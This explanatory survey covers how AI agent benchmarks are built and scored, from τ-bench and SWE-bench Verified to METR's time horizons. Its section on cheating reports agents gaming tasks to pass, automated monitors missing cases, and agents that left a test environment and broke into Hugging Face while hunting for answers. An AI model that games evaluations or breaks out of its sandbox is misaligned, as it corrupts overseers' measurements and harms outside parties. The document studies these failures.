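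They then tested whether complicated agents do better than simple repetition on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. The example tests supplied with each problem told the agents when to try again. Kapoor and colleagues used three simple methods:

- **Retry** runs the same model up to five times.
- **Warming** does the same but makes the output more random each time.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones.

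Warming was about as accurate as the best of three published agents. One of the three, Reflexion, which writes lessons about its failures, cost over 50% more than warming. Another, LATS, which searches through alternative programs, cost over 50 times more.

Some of Reflexion's improvement on HumanEval may therefore have come from extra attempts rather than the lessons, although Shinn and colleagues' small test on harder problems suggested that the lessons helped too. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such methods may be useful on harder tasks. But they argue that an agent's higher accuracy is weak evidence for its design if the agent also cost more to run.

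Some researchers recommend publishing accuracy and cost together. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. In HAL, the most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

However, a model's price can change when its abilities don't. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would change its position in a comparison of accuracy and cost. Token counts let readers recalculate the cost at current prices, but comparing models by tokens can give different results from comparing them by dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for accuracy and dollars in only one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that people choosing a product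 use dollar costs, and that researchers studying what makes models better use measures such as training compute.

### One success or success every time

Retrying works when a failed attempt does no harm. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong flight can't fix the mistake just by running again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how consistently agents succeed. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database.

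Programming benchmarks often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark averages these estimates over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. Its ordinary success rate is 75%, its pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%, and its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could form a very different view of the agent.

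GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which readers cannot tell from the 61% alone.

### How an empty reply can pass

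τ-bench gives each run a score of 1 or 0:

*r* = *r*(database) × *r*(reply)

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. For example, one customer asks how much she could save in each of two ways, so the messages must include "54.04" and "41.64".

Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. The database should then stay as it was, and the grader requires no particular words in the reply. An agent that does nothing and returns an empty reply therefore passes both checks and earns 1 × 1 = 1, the full score.

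Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that impossible tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that did nothing would pass all of these, so it would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%. With only 50 tasks, a three-point gap means little by itself, but GPT-4o must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%. The grader can catch an agent that makes a forbidden change, but it can't distinguish an agent that explains the policy from one that ignores the customer.

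HAL found another problem in a scaffold from τ-bench's official code. The scaffold's solved examples included tasks from the test. HAL's researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
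| WebArena | The grader accepted irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents were not fully separated from the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The environment can also cause failures that look like the agent's fault. In three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A success rate also treats all failures alike, so an agent that leaks the user's credit card details scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer.

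Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist that covers whether a task requires the ability it claims to test, whether the grader accepts only real successes, and how researchers report known flaws. One item is to report the score of a trivial agent, which would have exposed τ-bench's problem with almost no effort. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they removed an overestimate of 33 points.

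A checklist's results depend on how carefully people apply it. Zhu and colleagues judged the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be solvable because each one came with a real programmer's fix, but OpenAI later found that some were nearly impossible for anyone who had not seen that fix.

### The rise and decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. More than half come from two of them, the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. The agent receives a report of a problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change has not broken anything else. In the first results, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

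Some of the low scores came from flaws in the benchmark, since its tests could reject correct solutions and its problem descriptions could be ambiguous. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding agents. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

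In that month the company announced that it would stop reporting the scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
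- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for extra work. One original fix had solved three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.
- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. If no agent could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% agents had already reached. The remaining differences between top models would then be a poor measure of their programming ability.

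A model can still pass a flawed problem if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, and connected it with a later release of the software. This is contamination, meaning that test material was in the model's training data.

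OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for knowledge of the problems. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on test material. But GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to elicit them, so the experiment does not measure how many points contamination added to any model's score.

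Other errors made scores too high. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of the Verified problems without a correct fix because the tests missed important cases. Because some tests were too strict and others too lenient, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct an overall score.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, though a public benchmark can become contaminated after its release. OpenAI also supports writing new problems in private and having trained people grade the results, but both are expensive.

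### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a correct code change may be too badly written to use. METR found in 2026 that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, would reject roughly half of agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around this judgement. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change. Lu and colleagues report that their grader wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's does.

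In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks, including security fixes and speed improvements. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score based on the criteria they meet.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
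|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In the new version, the gap between these models' highest and lowest scores grew from under 8 points to nearly 22, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so these figures do not show which change caused the differences.

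Because the scoring gives partial credit, a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. Maintainers also disagree about style and design, so the criteria depend partly on who wrote them. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also get a passing result by breaking the rules of the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, including these:

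| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the rates of the two Google models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight, so knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict its rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination, which also makes its results harder for others to check.

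In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating raised scores by testing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and reviewing every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were invalid.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest instructions. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are rough.

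Reviewers can remove the invalid passes they find, but few people can read thousands of long records, so reviewers often use a language model to search for suspicious runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case its software found, but warns that the software may have missed others. A low reported rate of cheating can therefore mean either that agents rarely cheated or that the review missed many cases.

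Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on Gray Swan's results, describes the incident.

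### What a score has to state

A reader needs at least five pieces of information to interpret an agent's score:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, the date and the reasoning setting. HAL found that some providers replace a model without changing its name. |
| Scaffold | The version, prompts, tools and limits, and whether anyone designed it for this benchmark |
| Attempts | The number per task, how they combine into one score, and how much results vary between runs |
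| Cost | The total in dollars at stated prices, along with the number of tokens |
| Grader | What counts as success, known errors, the score of an agent that does nothing, and any review for cheating |

Few published results include all of this. The τ-bench paper named GPT-4o's scaffold, described the grader and reported how success changed over repeated attempts. It did not report that an agent that did nothing could score 38% on the airline tasks.

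## Measuring agents by the length of task they complete

A success rate applies to one benchmark, so a score on web tasks can't be converted into one on bug fixing. A benchmark also stops showing progress once agents solve nearly all of it. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, uses human working time as a common scale. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which each agent succeeds on half its attempts, called the agent's 50% time horizon.

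### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks: 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
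| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The people were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. Failed attempts do not count, although people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time themselves.

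Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeded if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. To describe the fall, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

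*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Each agent has two fitted numbers, the horizon *h* and the slope β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and, with logarithms to base 2, an invented slope of 0.7. Each doubling of the task's length then lowers the number inside σ by 0.7:

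| Human time | β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.7 | 33% |
| 4 hours | −1.4 | 20% |

With a slope of 2, the same agent would succeed at 98% of 15-minute tasks and 2% of four-hour tasks.

All of these lengths are the time a human takes to do the task. An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes or run all night, and its running time does not affect the calculation. The horizon therefore does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

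An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length tends to solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. This would happen in about 60% of the sets of runs if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance for each task. It happened in 83%.

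### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

In the original data, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for language models, every horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes.

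They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. An early GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The new set gave the same long-run trend but faster recent growth:

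| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the original estimates for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. Both columns show growth speeding up, but the choice of tasks affects the result. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the first GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend steeper.

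The models soon outgrew the longer tasks as well. In the table below, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
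| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because locating the 50% point requires failures as well as successes. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so few tasks were clearly too hard for it. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought it would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

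### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

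This is far ahead of the original trend. At seven months per doubling, o3's 110-minute horizon would have grown to about 12 hours by November 2026. Kwa and colleagues had also projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from a horizon of one 40-hour week and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would get there in about seven months, around the middle of 2027.

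These estimates cover tasks that software can check. Developers can train agents on such tasks by reinforcement learning, because every attempt gets a quick and clear score. Choosing a research direction gives no such score, and a bad choice may take months to show. The update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment, two of which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes, based on an article in MIT Technology Review:

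- Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They did not consider any of them useful.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did this less well than people.

The first result is striking because METR designs evaluations itself, so the judges knew what a useful one looks like. But a count of zero does not show how close the best design came to being useful. The second task is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with humans.

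METR had seen signs of the same weakness in earlier tests. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its result in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

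### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function *f* of it, which can rise at different rates but never fall:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

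Here α is the agent's ability, and β is the same for all agents. The fitted *f* was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for agents than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal tenfold steps.

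Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on groups of tasks they left out of the fit. The new curves predicted success better than METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

The correction affects the overall trend less. Human time still predicts difficulty well across the whole range, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability α instead of its horizon and rescaled the values, the result almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are misleading. However, the data stop at 30 hours. Difficulty could level off or rise sharply beyond that, and the latest horizons are now in that range.

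The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because too few people had succeeded or there was no usable measurement. METR then treats every time as exact. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without that assumption:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
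|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. More capable people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could mean that true growth is faster than the chart shows. This possible bias remains untested because METR has not released the necessary data.

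A horizon also depends on whose time it measures. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make some real fixes to METR's own code. The agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. A task that takes a skilled newcomer a week might therefore take someone who knows the code a day or less.

### Work unlike the test tasks

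The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's tasks cover programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace. The original tasks were also tidier than most real work. A program could score all of them, agents did not have to deal with other agents, and few tasks limited the resources an agent could use.

To test whether messiness mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves, which suggests that messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement. Even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score, so the result is weak evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

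In some fields the method may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of questions about videos and one of a broad range of paid work, which found that the time a task takes people was a poor guide to whether models succeeded at it. A time horizon means little for such tasks, because an agent may fail short ones and succeed at long ones.

Records from inside AI companies show a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the METR trend.

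The comparison is indirect because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models. The METR-based horizons are instead extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If the companies measured task length by the time their own experienced staff would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, but a gap would remain. METR's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary work an agent can take over, even if they accurately track progress on well-defined tasks.

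### Success rates above 50%

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons. These were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The constant-risk model that Ord proposed in 2025 predicts how the two horizons should be related. Under that model, the 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *q* is

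*t* = *h* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

For an 80% success rate, this gives a task length of 0.322*h*, or about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three such tasks in a row would all succeed 0.8³ = 51% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the length is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the 0.322 predicted by a constant failure rate, given how noisy the data were. But the other models' ratios were between about 0.17 and 0.25, so a constant rate seems to make the 80% horizon somewhat too long. The declining-risk curve that Ord later accepted gives a ratio of 0.15 for AI agents, which makes the 80% horizon slightly too short.

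The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, using the invented slope of 0.7 for the logistic curve.

| | Constant risk | Logistic curve | Declining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 38 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

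All three curves agree at 50% by design and are within about a factor of two at 80%, but they differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%, so their data cannot be used to determine which curve is right for highly reliable work. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 has to test it at that success rate.

A constant risk of failure fits people's results less well than agents' results. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant risk would put their success rate below 1% for 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but the figures also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

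Ord's model also implies a delay between agents completing tasks of a given length half the time and completing them reliably. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If they double every 3.6 months, the delays are about six months and just under two years.

### Tasks that take weeks

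Cotra questions whether a time horizon still means much once it reaches several weeks. Debugging one failed test is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project and others could do the parts, so there might be no limit to the size of project they could handle.

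Cotra doubts this would fully work. People benefit from understanding the whole project they work on, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that people cannot do in parallel.

Reliability also remains a problem when the work is divided. One failed part can spoil the project unless someone notices the failure and has an agent redo that part, which requires a way to check each part.
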